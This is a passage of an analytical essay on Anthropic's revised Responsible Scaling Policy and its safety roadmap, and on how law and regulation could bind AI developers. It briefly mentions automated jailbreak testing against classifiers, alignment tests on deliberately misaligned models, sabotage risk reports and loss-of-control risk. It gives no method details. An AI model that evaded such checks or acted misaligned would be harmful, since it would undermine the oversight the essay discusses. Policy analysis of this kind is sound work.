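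Anthropic gave up less than it might seem, though the timing looks bad. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case about misalignment risks, and it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two decisions are also too few to show what caused them. OpenAI's treatment of Astra also fits the pattern, because the company made its formal finding once it judged its safeguards sufficient, when declaring the threshold reached no longer meant a long wait.

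### What the critics think Anthropic gave up

People make promises partly because they expect their judgement to be worse later. An AI company can think about a dangerous model more calmly two years before it has one than in the week before a profitable release. If it reconsiders its commitments when the threshold is near, it loses much of the benefit of having thought ahead. Some of the critics' complaints are therefore about foresight as well as trust.

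Many of these critics had followed the policy closely for years. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people had taken jobs because of it. They argued that the if-then structure was the policy's main contribution to safety, so removing it was not an ordinary update. If Anthropic could change the promise whenever its leaders disagreed with the result, they said, then the promise had always depended only on what those leaders thought. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

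Mowshowitz, a long-standing critic of the frameworks, makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He sympathises with a company that can't yet name all its red lines but thinks it's a bad sign if it can't name any. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, he says, but "They decide what is a good argument." He thinks the most important commitments are the Risk Reports, the roadmap, and the power of certain executives and oversight bodies to veto large advances in capability.

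Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it was costly, and they didn't expect people to react the same way to a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified the release. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

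They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, but that would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and openly explain why. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. The Future of Life Institute goes further and wants companies to restore their pause commitments.

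The arithmetic of buffers supports the critics on one point. A company that isn't willing to pause needs a much earlier trigger, so Anthropic should have moved its thresholds earlier when it gave up the pause. For automated research, version 3.0 instead dropped the nearer of the old policy's two thresholds, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and kept only the more distant one. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

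The evidence better supports Karnofsky's prediction that risk reports would be franker if the company did not have to fear the consequences of its own conclusions. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of the reports, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lot of new information that it didn't have to reveal, some of it alarming. His praise assumes that the company didn't leave out the worst of it, which readers of the public version can't check.

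### The roadmap's first eight months

The roadmap's goals are listed, dated and, in most cases, measured, so it may be as calculative as the policy it supplements, even though it was meant to replace rigid triggers with something more flexible. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording, so an outsider can compare what the company set out to do with what it did.

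| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met, but Anthropic set no further goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic considers it met |
| Check that models and their training follow Anthropic's published "constitution" for its Claude models | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with part of the work less extensive than planned |
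| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants in its reward programme | 1 January 2027 | Met early |

The jailbreak goal shows the method at its best. Anthropic said beforehand that it would judge success by comparing its own findings with those of hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. It then built an automated system and tried it on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. The result is specific enough for other people to question, although Anthropic set and graded the test itself and covered only classifiers for biological weapons, when the goal had also mentioned chemical ones.

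One security project shows why flexibility can help. Anthropic set a target date of 15 May for the first phase of a prototype for working under extreme security. It moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. This addressed the imbalance Karnofsky had complained about. The company later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal's substance, although it had not concentrated on the physical security measures in the original plan.

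The alignment goal is more worrying. Anthropic had planned to test its arguments for its models' alignment thoroughly, probably by trying its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. It did some of this testing and published the findings, but it did less than it had planned. It also tried a new check on a sample of its training data and stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a good reason to drop the check, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the rest of the goal. As of 19 October, the roadmap contained no dated goal for alignment, although version 3.0 had promised concrete plans for it. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would be most effective.

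Outsiders know about the shortfall because Anthropic reported it, so the public grading partly worked. But the company could remove the goal without having to delay anything. One of its new goals is even easier to satisfy, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for governing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to propose one.

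The roadmap includes a forecast, which an if-then commitment doesn't need. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams, or speed it up dramatically, as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. An anticipatory developer should work backwards from an expected danger in this way. However, the target date for the broadest security goal is 1 July 2027, which would be too late if the systems reached that level in early 2027.

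If models improve faster than expected, they reach a capability threshold sooner and a trigger takes effect sooner too, but the target dates on a roadmap stay the same until someone changes them. This is Walker's objection to plans based on a single forecast. A developer has reason to use both a roadmap and a trigger, because the roadmap helps get work started early and the trigger sets the point by which it must be finished.

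### How safety researchers think about rules

Researchers in industrial safety have argued about the same problem for decades. In a 2013 review of the literature on safety rules, Andrew Hale and David Borys contrasted two views. In the first, experts work out the best way to do a job and impose it as a limit on what workers may choose, so a violation is an error that managers should prevent. In the second, rules are patterns of behaviour that grow out of experience, and part of workers' skill is knowing how to adapt them to situations that rule-makers didn't foresee.

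Hale and Borys saw strengths in both and recommended that organisations manage rules as a continuing process. People who use a rule should help to write it, managers should watch how it works in practice, and the organisation should have a recognised way to handle exceptions and revise the rule. On this account, Karnofsky is right that nobody should treat the first version of a safety policy as sacred, and frequent revision is healthy if it responds to what people learn from using the rules.

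But the comparison doesn't fully support version 3.0, because discretion is safer with the skilled workers in this literature than with Anthropic's executives. The workers often face the danger themselves, and they know details of the job that their managers don't. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They know a lot about the models, but they also answer for the company's commercial success, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm work elsewhere.

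Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued for firmer rules in 2011, drawing on cases including the Texas City refinery disaster and the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. He regarded risk management and rule-following as complementary, but thought that general principles of risk management give very little guidance to the person making the final decision. He therefore argued that companies should turn those principles into rules wherever they can. He thought rules were needed just as much for decisions about design and investment, although they are more controversial there.

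The decision to release or pause a model is a good candidate for such a rule. The benefit of going ahead is large and immediate, while the chance of disaster is small and hard to estimate, so a company that weighs every case separately may never decide to pause. OpenAI's rule that staff have 30 minutes to explain an alarm is the kind of instruction Hopkins has in mind. Equally firm rules about which new hazards to look for would make less sense, because nobody knows enough to write them. A developer could therefore set firm rules about when to stop and leave its staff free to decide where to look, but version 3.0 loosened the rules about stopping.

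### Frameworks as legal duties

The law could hold a company to its promises if the company can't be trusted to do so itself. California's SB 53 already makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states also require reports on models' capabilities and risks.

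These laws make a company's own commitments legally binding, which could discourage it from making specific ones. A developer that commits to pausing at a certain test score may break the law if it continues, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" takes little risk. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, as Williams and Freund mention. This may let it keep more ambitious aims in its main policy, but a court wouldn't necessarily enforce its best-known promises.

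Neither state law seems to require developers to forecast when their models will become dangerous, but the European Union's Code of Practice does. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also commit to proceeding with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, although they largely set the criteria themselves.

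Of the three, the Code therefore comes closest to combining a binding rule with foresight. It also partly addresses Karnofsky's worry about staff who follow a rule's wording but ignore its purpose. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Code states that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose because AI develops so quickly. But a company could meet the forecasting requirement with a range too wide to guide anyone's planning.

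### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic has meanwhile asked for stricter laws than these. In June 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. The Spanish-language Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

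- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
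- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The last principle is an if-then commitment run by the government. Amodei proposes no thresholds himself and would leave them to a qualified agency. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for changing its own policy, since a law would bind careless rivals too. He presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. In effect, Anthropic now thinks that promises to stop should mainly be legal requirements.

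This position is vulnerable if legislatures don't pass the law. Karnofsky himself thought in February that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Williams and Freund argued that a company that sees regulation as the only solution should campaign for it harder than Anthropic then did. Amodei's essays answer some of that criticism, but Anthropic has dropped its old promise, and without legislation nothing equally strict has replaced it.

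Other objections concern the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to restrain the officials, and that leading companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier developers, which would spare smaller firms the cost of compliance but wouldn't stop the large ones from influencing the thresholds.

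Lawmakers would also have to decide what to measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule based on assessed risk, for instance that a company must keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent per month. This would reward developers for choosing safer methods, which a capability threshold doesn't do directly, but it depends on subjective estimates. A waiting period is much cruder, but an inspector could check compliance using dates and the company's usage records.

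A public agency would face the same ambiguous test results as Anthropic, and it might hesitate just as long before calling a model dangerous. But it wouldn't lose revenue by making that finding, and its decision would apply to every developer at once. In the arithmetic above, the company stayed silent after comparing what it would lose by declaring the danger with what it would lose if caught hiding it. An agency that can demand the evidence and make the finding itself takes that choice away from the company.
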